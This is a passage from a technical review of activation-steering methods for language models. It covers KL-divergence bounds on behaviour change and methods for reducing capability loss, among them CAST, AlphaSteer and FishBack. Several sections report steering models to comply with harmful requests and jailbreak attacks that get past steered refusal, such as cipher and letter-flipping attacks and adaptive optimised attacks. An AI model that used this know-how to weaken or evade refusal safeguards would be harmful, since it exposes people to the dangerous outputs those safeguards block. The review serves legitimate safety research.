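The proof assumes that extreme rewards are no more common under the original model than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a yes-or-no behaviour, σ can be ½. The proof's upper bound on the gain from a divergence of 1.76 nats is then 94 percentage points, while the largest gain actually possible is 80 points if the behaviour starts at 10%.

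Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced the ceiling with an exact value. They consider the model that maximises average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the price of moving away from the original. A standard result gives its probabilities as

Q(y) = P(y)e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes them add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives ln(Q/P) = r/λ − ln Z. The average of the left side is KL(Q‖P) under Q and −KL(P‖Q) under P. Subtracting the second average from the first removes Z and leaves

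gain = λ[KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which measures the change in both directions. In the cheerful example, with a reward of 1 for a cheerful answer and 0 for any other, λ is 0.228 and each divergence is 1.76 nats. The formula then gives the correct gain of 0.8.

The square-root ceiling and the new formula agree when rewards follow an exact bell curve, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far in calling the ceiling unachievable. The new formula is more useful because it holds for any distribution of rewards and can be rewritten so that it can be estimated from the original model's samples alone. About 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough.

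They compared this limit with real methods on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful requests safely. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every divergence tested, with n up to 10,000. An earlier paper, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), had proved that the two converge for large n in a simplified model. PPO and GRPO, two common algorithms for training a model on rewards, gained much less reward for the same divergence, so they changed the models more than that gain required. The comparison covers only these two training algorithms and fairly small models, and it measured reward, not performance on other tasks.

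### Divergence is not capability loss

Researchers often treat a low KL divergence as evidence that a model has kept its abilities. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, a method that trains a steering intervention under a KL limit, give a theorem to support this. For accuracy, it implies that

|change in accuracy| ≤ √(KL/2)

The guarantee rules out a loss of more than one percentage point only if the divergence is tiny, below 0.0002 nats. The divergence must also be measured on the capability questions, since a model's outputs can change a lot on requests for medical advice and not at all on arithmetic.

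Under the theorem, a large divergence allows a large loss of capability but doesn't cause one. If a model begins one answer in a thousand with "Certainly", making it do so every time takes at least 6.9 nats and need not change any fact it states. But a change of only 0.044 nats can lower accuracy from 90% to 80% if it moves probability from right answers to wrong ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* similarly warns against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because some methods increase it through changes unrelated to the reward.

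Comparing a steered model's divergence with the minimum shows how much of the change the behaviour didn't require. The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If a steering vector shifts every next-token distribution by 0.05 nats, a 200-token answer diverges by 10 nats. Raising cheerfulness from 10% to 90% requires only 1.76 nats, so the other 8.24 come from changes within the groups of cheerful and non-cheerful answers. Some of those changes may be harmless rewording, but any loss of accuracy beyond what reweighting the two groups causes must come from them.

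## Can a better-chosen push give the same control for less?

A steering vector usually changes a model's outputs far more than the behaviour requires. One way to reduce the excess is to keep steering every input but choose the direction or shape of the push more carefully. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do this, and most solve versions of the same small optimisation problem.

### The cheapest push for a given effect

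Suppose a push δ changes the behaviour by vᵀδ, its dot product with the behaviour's direction v. Suppose also that a matrix Σ records how costly it is to push in each direction, so that the push costs δᵀΣδ. To change the behaviour by a fixed amount b as cheaply as possible, we

minimise δᵀΣδ subject to vᵀδ = b

At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, 2Σδ, must be parallel to v. Otherwise we could change δ slightly, keep vᵀδ the same and lower the cost. So δ is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, and the constraint sets its length:

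δ = bΣ⁻¹v / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The cost of this push is b²/(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

For example, let Σ = diag(1, 9), so that a push in the second direction causes nine times the capability loss of an equal push in the first, and let v = (1, 1)/√2. Ordinary steering pushes along v and causes a loss of 5b². The best push with the same effect is b(1.27, 0.14), which causes a loss of 1.8b². It is 28% longer but hardly moves in the more damaging direction. Because the loss grows with the square of the effect, the best push gives 1.67 times as much behavioural change as ordinary steering for the same loss.

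The capability loss is still not zero. It can be zero only if some direction with a component along v causes no loss. With Σ = diag(1, 0), for example, the push (0, 1.41b) would cause none. Whether such a push can change the behaviour depends on what Σ measures. If Σ measures every change to the output on the prompt being steered, a push that causes no loss can't change the behaviour, because it doesn't change the output. If Σ measures only changes on other inputs, or in a short list of capabilities, a push could change the behaviour with no measured loss.

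Like KL divergence, this measure penalises improvements as well as harm, so minimising it wouldn't lead to gains like the one from Astra's edit against looping.

### Costs based on ordinary activations

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents COAST, a method that aims to leave the model's other features undisturbed. A push δ changes the reading of a feature f by fᵀδ, so the average squared change over all features is δᵀΣδ, where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of features, so COAST replaces Σ with the average of hhᵀ over the model's activations h on ordinary text. The estimated disturbance is then larger for a push along a direction in which ordinary activations have large components.

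COAST also keeps the activation's length fixed, but it fixes the cosine between the steered activation and the behaviour's direction rather than vᵀδ. In three dimensions, activations of a given length form a sphere, and those with the required cosine form a circle of latitude around the behaviour's direction. COAST starts at the point on this circle nearest the original activation and moves along the circle to the point where the loss of capability is smallest. If all directions reduce capability equally, the starting point is already the best one, and COAST gives the same result as Slerp (spherical linear interpolation), which rotates the activation straight towards the behaviour's direction.

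The researchers steered four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests. They measured capability on tinyBenchmarks, which has 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. At the same rate of compliance, COAST had an accuracy advantage of up to 20% over adding a vector. But its advantage over Slerp was tiny. These are averages over the full range of steering strengths:

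| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

So the improvement over addition seems to come almost entirely from rotating the activation without changing its length. The choice of Σ adds little.

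Nguyen and colleagues defend their cost measure by showing that Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell as the measure rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. However, the data points come from running two methods at different strengths, so almost any quantity that grows with strength, including the length of the push, could show a similar correlation.

Choosing a push with this Σ can also favour one that leaves the normal range of activations sooner. Suppose ordinary activations are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 3 along the second, so Σ is again diag(1, 9). For b = 1, the push chosen with Σ moves the activation 1.27 standard deviations, while the push along v moves it only 0.75. If damage comes from leaving the activation manifold, Σ therefore favours the wrong directions. Keeping the length of the push fixed limits this problem but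 doesn't remove it.

### Rotating within a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, restrict the push to a single plane. One axis of the plane, b₁, is a refusal direction found from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The other, b₂, captures how this direction varies between layers. The method takes the part p of each activation that lies in the plane and rotates it to a chosen angle θ:

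h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

If the first two axes define the plane, the activation (3, 4, 12) becomes (5, 0, 12) at 0° and (−5, 0, 12) at 180°. Its length stays at 13, and the third number never changes.

The restriction also limits control. The activation's cosine with b₁ can't exceed ‖p‖/‖h‖, which is 5/13 or 0.38 in this example, however far the method rotates it. That may be why Gemma 2 9B complied less than 10% of the time when Nguyen and colleagues used Angular Steering. Addition reached 30–40% compliance, but accuracy fell by 10–20%.

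Vu and Nguyen steered six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters around the full circle in steps of 10°. The models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back, though the effect on Gemma was weak. Accuracy on tinyBenchmarks mostly stayed close to the unsteered level, and sometimes exceeded it. The exception was Qwen2.5 3B, whose accuracy fell on every benchmark between about 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen suspect the plane also contained a competing feature. Some of the drop on the mathematics test came from correct answers in the wrong format.

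These benchmark runs used an adaptive version that rotates an activation only if it has a positive component along the refusal direction. Activations on harmless prompts usually have a negative one, so the method probably left many of them unchanged during the benchmarks. The good scores are therefore partly evidence for steering fewer activations, which is a different remedy from choosing a better push.

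Without this condition, models with 7 billion parameters or more wrote coherently at every rotation angle, but both 3-billion-parameter models often became incoherent. Qwen mixed Chinese refusal phrases into its answers to English prompts. Rotation avoids the damage caused by lengthening an activation, but it can still disturb anything else represented in the plane.

### Measuring cost by the change in output

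Other methods measure the size of a push u with the Fisher information F, because a small push causes a KL divergence of about ½uᵀFu. At the last layer, ½uᵀFu is half the variance of the changes the push makes to the tokens' scores, with each token weighted by its current probability. If the push raises every score equally, the variance is zero and the probabilities don't change.

Suppose a model chooses between "yes" and "no", and a push raises the score of "yes" by 0.2. If both words start at 50%, the variance is 0.01 and the divergence is about 0.005 nats. If "yes" starts at 99%, the divergence is only about 0.0002 nats. The same push can therefore cause much more divergence on one prompt than on another.

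A push at an earlier layer passes through the remaining layers before it affects the scores. The Jacobian J records how much each number in the last activation changes for a small change in each number at the steered layer. The last activation then changes by about Jδ, so the divergence is about ½δᵀGδ, where

G = JᵀFJ

This is the Fisher information "pulled back" to the steered layer. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on how the model happens to store its information. An engineer could rescale some of a layer's numbers and adjust the next layer to compensate, without changing any output. That would change lengths and angles at that layer, and therefore which push looks shortest, but the size of a given change, as measured by the Fisher information, would stay the same.

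### Fisher steering at matched control

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses G as Σ and requires a fixed change in a concept's score. For larger changes, it takes several steps and recalculates the direction after each one. On models with 8 billion parameters, it uses approximations, including a fixed Jacobian, because the exact calculation would take too much memory and time.

The experiments steered models to change the form of a verb, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Each method had to give the new form the same share of the probability (30%, 50%, 70% or 90%). The researchers then measured the KL divergence among all the other tokens. The table shows how many times larger this divergence was than FishBack's, at the median:

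| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation addition | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| FishBack with all directions equally costly | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row isolates the benefit of G, because the rest of the procedure is the same. However, CAA caused less divergence than FishBack in about three cases out of ten, and the comparison leaves out cases in which either method failed to reach the target. The results for the larger models come from early and middle layers. About three-quarters of the way through these models, G no longer gave a significant advantage.

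Wang and colleagues prove that, for small pushes, steering that treats all directions as equally damaging can never beat steering with G. But the proof uses G to measure damage, so it can't show that G is the right measure. Their main results include no capability benchmark, and changing "run" to "runs" is much simpler than changing how a model treats its users. FishBack improves the trade-off between control and output divergence, but its effect on capability is unknown.

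### Following a cheaper path

A large change in behaviour may need a path of many small steps. Besides the straight and curved paths described earlier, Wurgaft and colleagues analysed a third kind, pullback steering, which takes the shortest path when distance is measured using the model's ordinary outputs.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared paths that minimise Fisher cost with Euclidean paths, which treat all directions equally. Picozzi recalculated the direction of both kinds of path after every step, and tested them on 216 prompts and 18 combinations of model and target. For the same change in the target, the Fisher paths accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL divergence.

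Picozzi could also predict the advantage before steering. In tests on 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the measured advantage was a median of 97% of the predicted one. The prediction became less accurate for larger pushes. At three increasing sizes, the measured advantage averaged 92%, 86% and 76% of the prediction.

These ratios are much larger than *FishBack*'s, but the two studies measure different things. Picozzi adds up the divergence between each step and the next, while *FishBack* compares the start with the end. Some of Picozzi's targets are also log-odds between two answers, such as a true and a false capital city, which can shift with very little divergence. If each answer has a probability of only 0.1%, the best possible push can shift their log-odds by 1 with a divergence of about 0.00025 nats, and the model would still write something else 99.8% of the time. A large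 reduction in the divergence needed to shift log-odds therefore doesn't guarantee an equal reduction in the divergence needed to change visible behaviour.

Another of Picozzi's experiments is closer to ordinary steering because it uses the same push on many prompts. Picozzi computed each push from four prompts, using the average Fisher cost over four reference prompts, and applied it unchanged to eight new prompts. The average change was in the intended direction in all 24 settings across four models. On continuations of the reference prompts, the outputs changed about 3 to 6 times less than under a Euclidean push.

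However, those were the same reference prompts that set the penalty, so the result doesn't show that other prompts were protected. Picozzi also applied the Fisher correction to fine-tuning and cautions that the fine-tuning result doesn't show that capability is preserved more broadly. The steering results have the same limitation.

### Optimising a push for each prompt

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* uses Fisher information as a penalty instead of fixing the amount of control. Its method, MISVO, finds a separate vector uₜ for every token position in the answer to a single prompt, and adds it just before the model computes its word scores. It tries to maximise

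average reward − (λ/2) Σ uₜᵀFₜuₜ

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Fₜ is the average Fisher information at position t over answers from the unsteered model.

In each round, MISVO generates a batch of answers, scores them and moves the vectors towards the word choices in the better ones, while the penalty pulls the vectors back towards zero. After 16 or 32 rounds, which take 256 or 1,024 answers per prompt, it returns the best answer it has found.

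On programming problems, the reward was the share of tests a program passed. With MISVO, the smallest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 73.9%, compared with 70.3% for best-of-n with the same number of answers. Gemma 3 4B scored 76.1% with MISVO and 73.9% with best-of-n, and Llama 3 8B scored 73.3% with either method. The steering was aimed at passing these tests, so the scores don't measure whether unrelated abilities survived. However, MISVO uses each set of vectors for only one prompt, so the vectors can't damage the model's answers to other prompts.

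A comparison on 100 conversational prompts measured output divergence directly:

| Method | Reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Steering with a penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Best of 256 answers | 8.89 | not measured |

The Fisher penalty gave more reward than unpenalised steering with less than a third of the divergence. Whether it beats a penalty on length is unclear, because the researchers didn't compare the two at the same reward and the length penalty may have been too strong. A divergence of 47.5 nats is also large, so the method is "minimally invasive" only compared with other steering of this kind. The formula in the previous section gives a maximum of 4.5 nats for best-of-n with 256 answers, although the two figures are averages over different texts.

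### Removing the sharp part of a vector

Another approach is to remove the most disruptive part of an existing steering vector. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) identify that part with a matrix they call the steering Hessian. They pick a token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "I" at the start of "I can't help with that", and measure how −log p(token) curves as the steering vector changes. The curvature is high in a sharp direction, so a small change in the vector along it can have a large effect that varies between inputs.

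The main term of this matrix is the pulled-back Fisher information, averaged over prompts. Sharp directions are therefore largely the ones that FishBack would treat as costly. The method removes the vector's components along the 15 sharpest directions, e₁ to e₁₅:

v′ = v − Σ (eᵢ · v)eᵢ

In the two-number example, this would mean dropping the second component and lengthening the first to keep the same effect. The capability lost would be 2b², close to the minimum of 1.8b².

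Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The part they removed made up only 1–5% of the CAA vector's squared length, yet the cleaned vectors did better than the originals in all 25 combinations of model, layer and task that the team tested on written answers. The tasks were expressing positive sentiment, disagreeing with misconceptions and refusing harmful requests.

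The largest gains were on refusal. Qwen2.5 7B refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. CAA vectors meant to increase refusal lowered this to 36–44%, and the cleaned vectors raised it to 88–98%. Much of this gain came from repairing vectors that had pushed the wrong way. But in the four cases where CAA had reduced refusal, the cleaned vector still beat a reversed copy of the original by 23 to 38 points.

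Removing the sharp part also lowered output divergence, but it remained large. On Llama 3.1 8B, at a strength of 3, the CAA vector changed each next-token distribution by about 19 nats, and cleaning the vector reduced this to roughly 5 or 6 nats per token. In the earlier example, raising cheerfulness from 10% to 90% needed only 1.76 nats for an entire answer. The main tests scored the target behaviours and didn't cover mathematics or general knowledge, so they can't show how much capability the cleaned vectors preserved.

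The sharp directions probably carry part of the wanted effect too. For sycophancy in Llama, removing 25 of them worked less well than removing five.

Azizi and colleagues also compared the 15 sharpest directions with the 15 along which activations vary most. The two sets overlapped no more than random sets would. This is another reason to doubt COAST's Σ, which uses the size of ordinary activations to estimate how much harm a push will do.

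### Removing the part that weakens safety

Lower output divergence is only an indirect sign that a model still works as before. A method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 instead targets a specific harm, the tendency of steering vectors to make models easier to jailbreak. Li and colleagues had already found that removing the known refusal direction from a vector prevents little of this harm. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, therefore use training to find a better direction r to remove:

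v* = v − (r · v)r

They then restore the vector to its original length. Training chooses r to make words of refusal at least as likely on harmful requests as they were before steering. The outputs on prompts about the target behaviour must also stay close to those under the original vector, and refusals of harmless requests must not become more likely. Each of these two constraints has a penalty that grows while the vector violates it and shrinks while the vector satisfies it.

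Li and Kasneci steered three models for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers, with and without jailbreaks:

| Steering | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
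| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The new vectors kept most or all of the behavioural effect, averaging 105% of the original on Qwen2.5 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5 14B. The improvement in safety also carried over to three kinds of jailbreak that training hadn't included. False refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

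These results are better evidence of collateral loss than a fall in KL divergence, because they measure the harm directly at nearly the same level of control. On Qwen2.5 7B and Llama, most of the lost safety was clearly not needed to produce the behaviour. On average, the method nearly eliminates this one kind of loss. Some remains in the worst combination of behaviour and attack on Llama, where 8.3% of answers were unsafe with the method, compared with 4.7% in the worst case without steering and 51.2% with the original vectors.

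This result depends on the constraints. When Li and Kasneci removed both constraints while steering Llama for corrigibility, false refusals rose by 50 points and the model became less corrigible than without steering. Removing more directions didn't help much. On Qwen2.5 7B, removing a second one lowered the rate of unsafe answers by another two points but cut the effect on power-seeking by more than half.

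The main results cover safety, false refusals and the target behaviour, but not mathematics or general knowledge. Protecting arithmetic in the same way would require another constraint. Young's theory suggests that each added constraint leaves fewer directions for the push, and a fixed vector has to satisfy every constraint on every input.

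## Can the loss be avoided by steering only where it is needed?

Conditional steering applies a steering vector only to inputs or tokens that a test picks out. If the test excludes arithmetic problems, the model's arithmetic is unaffected, even if the vector would badly disrupt it. The difficulty is then in recognising where to apply the vector, rather than in finding a harmless one.

### A test before the push

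Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST that uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, here one for refusal. The condition vector c represents a kind of input, such as harmful requests. CAST changes the activation to

h′ = h + f(s)αv

where s measures how closely the activation h lines up with c. The gate f(s) is 1 if s passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, so CAST steers at full strength or not at all.

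Lee and colleagues built a gate for harmful requests in four steps:

1. They generated 4,050 harmful requests in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public collection.
2. They ran the model on both sets, averaged its activations over the tokens of each prompt, and took the direction along which these averages varied most. This gave a condition vector for each layer.
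3. They found the behaviour vector in a similar way, from harmless instructions followed by typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry, I can't") or of a compliant answer.
4. They searched for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separated the two sets of prompts. Their measure, the F1 score, penalises both missed harmful requests and false alarms.

The search also has to choose whether the test fires above or below the threshold, because harmful requests aren't always more similar to c than harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, the best test used layer 7 and fired when s was below 0.048. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, runs the test only while the model processes the prompt, so the test adds little computation.

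Lee and colleagues then tried 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Gates can also be combined, for example to refuse both hate speech and legal questions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one topic, which might suit a health assistant. This worked better for hate speech, which is unlike most other requests, than for legal opinions.

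### The arithmetic of gate errors

If a gate fires wrongly on a share q of ordinary inputs, and steering lowers accuracy by L points wherever it is active, the average loss is qL. With q = 2% and L = 20, that is 0.4 points, compared with 20 points for steering every input. Lee and colleagues' gates added between 0.8 and 2.2 points of false refusals, so 2% is realistic for inputs like theirs. But a refusal vector can stop the model from answering at all, so a model that is normally right 80% of the time loses 1.6 points if it refuses a random 2% of questions.

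The average loss can be small even when the loss on one kind of input is severe. If 2% of ordinary questions are about chemistry and the gate turns steering on for exactly those, the average loss is still 0.4 points, but accuracy in chemistry falls by 20 points.

CAST did worse when *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested it as a baseline. All three steered models scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Llama 3.1 8B refused most of the problems because they fell on the harmful side of the threshold. The search for a threshold penalises false alarms only on the kinds of prompt in the training set, and a set of everyday instructions may contain little mathematics.

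False alarms also matter more when the target is rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a gate with a 2% false-alarm rate steers about 20 harmless requests for every harmful one. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful requests.

### AlphaSteer: a push computed from the input

Sheng and colleagues replaced the gate and the vector with a single matrix Δ, which computes a different push for each activation:

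h′ = h + αΔh

They wanted Δh to be zero for ordinary prompts and equal to a refusal vector r for harmful ones.

For the first requirement, let the columns of a matrix H be the last-token activations from many ordinary prompts. The push is zero on all of them if ΔH = 0, which means that every row of Δ is orthogonal to every column of H. The directions orthogonal to all these columns form the null space of the ordinary activations.

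To find it, AlphaSteer computes the eigenvectors of HHᵀ. The eigenvalue for a direction u is

uᵀHHᵀu = ‖Hᵀu‖²

which is the sum of the squared components of the ordinary activations along u. An eigenvalue of zero therefore means that no ordinary activation in the set has any component in that direction. With these unused directions as the columns of a matrix U, the projection

P = UUᵀ

keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and deletes the rest. AlphaSteer sets Δ = WP, so ΔH = W(PH) = 0 whatever W is. If this held for every ordinary input, steering wouldn't cause the random disturbance on which Wolf and colleagues' theorem depends.

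The second requirement determines W. Let M hold the activations for harmful prompts, let X = PM be what remains of them after the projection, and let every column of R be a copy of r. AlphaSteer minimises

‖WX − R‖² + λ‖WP‖²

The first term pulls the push on each harmful prompt towards r, and the second discourages large entries in the matrix. Setting the gradient to zero gives W(XXᵀ + λP) = RXᵀ, so the solution is

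W = RXᵀ(XXᵀ + λP)⁺

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions where it isn't zero. Since there is a formula for W, no gradient descent is necessary. Fitting Δ for Llama 3.1 8B took 90 seconds.

### A case with three numbers

Imagine that activations have three numbers and that ordinary inputs use only the first two, as in (3, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 0). The null space is then the third axis, and P keeps only the third number. If a harmful input is (1, 0, 1), its projection is (0, 0, 1). Without the penalty (λ = 0), the formula gives

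Δh = h₃r

The harmful input receives exactly r and ordinary inputs receive nothing, even though the harmful input and (1, 0, 0) have the same first two numbers.

If the harmful input is moved closer, to (1, 0, 0.1), the map needs ten times the gain to produce the full push, because the third number is only 0.1. The map becomes Δh = 10h₃r. This does no harm if the third number of every ordinary input is exactly zero. But an ordinary input with noise of 0.02 in its third number now receives 0.2 of the full push instead of 0.02.

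The penalty doesn't solve this. With λ = 0.01, the gain falls from 10 to 5, which halves the push on both the noisy ordinary input and the harmful one. Changing α also scales both pushes by the same factor. The harmful input is always pushed five times as hard as the noisy one, because its third number is five times as large.

AlphaSteer can therefore disturb many inputs slightly, whereas CAST disturbs a few at full strength. If the loss grows with the square of the steering strength and is 20 points at full strength, an ordinary input steered at 0.2 of full strength loses 0.8 points. A gate that wrongly steers 2% of ordinary inputs at full strength loses less, 0.4 points on average. If AlphaSteer steered ordinary inputs at only 0.02 of full strength, the loss would be 0.008 points.

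### AlphaSteer's safety and capability results

Sheng and colleagues fitted Δ with about 14,000 ordinary prompts and 2,000 harmful ones. They tested it on 100 harmful questions, each disguised by seven jailbreak methods that weren't in the training data. They also measured how often the model answered the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, and how often a judge preferred its answers on AlpacaEval, where 50% means no change from the unsteered model.

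| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks refused | 49% → 93% | 21% → 97% | 25% → 98% |
| XSTest questions answered | 92.4% → 91.2% | 97.2% → 95.6% | 82.0% → 79.2% |
| AlpacaEval preference | 50.0% → 48.1% | 50.0% → 48.1% | 50.0% → 48.5% |
| MATH | 45% → 46% | 67% → 65% | 44% → 43% |
| GSM8K | 81% → 84% | 96% → 95% | 79% → 79% |

The researchers also added the same refusal vector r to every input. This stopped almost every jailbreak, but Llama then answered only 4% of the XSTest questions, and Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 96% to 1%. So nearly all of the loss came from steering inputs that didn't need it. AlphaSteer avoided most of the loss but refused slightly fewer jailbreaks. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it stopped 63% of attacks that hide the request in a cipher.

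Each mathematics score comes from only 100 questions. If steering changed one answer in ten, the margin of error on each change in score would be about ±6 points. The six changes average zero, which is stronger evidence against a loss than any one of them, but the margin of error on that average would still be about ±2.5 points.

Sheng and colleagues also tested an attack that O'Brien and colleagues had left out, in which the attacker knows about the steering. They used a program to optimise the attack text against the steered Llama model. The model still refused 95.5% of the requests with AlphaSteer, 79.5% when the refusal vector was added to every input, and 57.5% without steering.

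### Are the null directions really unused?

In practice, ordinary activations have at least a small component in nearly every direction. AlphaSteer therefore treats the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as if they were null. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is roughly 2,460 of 4,096. The researchers tried other shares on the same model:

| Share treated as null | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest answered | MATH | GSM8K |
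|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 92.8% | 45% | 81% |
| 30% | 92% | 92.4% | 47% | 80% |
| 60% | 93% | 91.2% | 46% | 84% |
| 90% | 98% | 88.4% | 42% | 78% |
| 99% | 99% | 78.0% | 23% | 33% |

Treating a larger share of the directions as null lets the map act on more of each harmful activation, but also on more of each ordinary one. On this model, treating between 30% and 60% as null gave strong control with little measured loss. Raising the share from 90% to 99% increased refusal by one point and lowered the GSM8K score by 45 points.

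For new ordinary prompts, between 95.9% and 99.3% of the activation's squared length lay in the directions that AlphaSteer protects. The part outside those directions was between 8% and 20% as long as the whole activation. How much damage this part does depends on how strongly Δ amplifies it. Sheng and colleagues found that the pushes on ordinary prompts were much shorter than those on harmful ones.

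As a harder test, the researchers made mathematics unfamiliar by removing it from the ordinary prompts. The protected part of a mathematics problem's activation fell from 97% to 92% of its squared length. Scores hardly changed on Llama and Gemma, but Qwen's GSM8K score was 91%, compared with 95% when mathematics was included. The other prompts evidently cover most of the directions that mathematics uses.

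Reducing the number of ordinary prompts did more harm. With 3,000 instead of about 14,000, Llama answered only 58% of the XSTest questions and its MATH score fell to 37%. Scores were lower still with 1,000. A set of 1,000 activations can span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, so at least 3,096 eigenvalues are exactly zero. These zeros result from the small sample, and ordinary inputs outside it may still use those directions.

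Unfamiliar attacks may instead produce too weak a push. Three of the four variants of a jailbreak that flips the order of letters or words succeeded at least 85% of the time against AlphaSteer at a strength of 0.4. At 0.5, the default for Llama, AlphaSteer refused between 84% and 100% of these attacks. So if performance on ordinary inputs starts to drop, the strength can't be lowered much without letting many of these attacks through.

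### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

An independent test found larger losses. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 requests per model that the model had answered harmfully. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five neighbours kept the request's structure and five reused its dangerous words. The steered model was meant to refuse the original and its variants but answer the neighbours.

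They compared AlphaSteer and CAST with unconditional steering and with AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength according to how harmful the input appears. These are averages over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| Unconditional steering | 90.3% | 51.6% | −16.5 |
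| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.4% | −1.3 |

Steering selectively clearly helped, but every method caused some loss. AlphaSteer lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by about 10 on both Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Canesse and colleagues put five worked examples before each MMLU question, so their prompts may differ from the short instructions that AlphaSteer learns to protect. They also retuned every method, so the losses may depend on the settings they chose.

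CAST on Llama is another example of how an average can mislead. MMLU fell by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered dropped from 97.1% to 70.8%. A gate can raise very few false alarms on exam questions and still raise many on requests near the boundary. With AlphaSteer, the same model answered 73.8% of the neighbours. It mostly answered harmless requests that contained dangerous words, but often refused those with the same structure as a harmful request.

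This loss is an unnecessary side effect, since a model can refuse a harmful request and still answer a similar harmless one. A better detector would reduce the loss. It doesn't have to use a single direction or matrix, and could even be a separate model that classifies the prompt.

### Learning a strength for each token

A gate can also open part of the way. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, developed DSAS, which gives every token a strength between 0 and 1 at each layer. It works with any steering operation T by mixing the original activation with the steered one:

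h′ = (1 − g)h + gT(h), where g = σ(w · h + b)

If T adds αv, the result is h + gαv, so g scales the added vector. Logistic regression finds w and b, and σ keeps g between 0 and 1.

For reducing toxic language, the regression used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence because they didn't know which tokens made a sentence toxic. They then compressed each average to five numbers before fitting the regression, because with 64 points in a space of more than a thousand dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any two groups by chance.

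They then looked for the lowest toxicity each method could reach without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3% of its original value:

| Method | Toxicity, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | Toxicity, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
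| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

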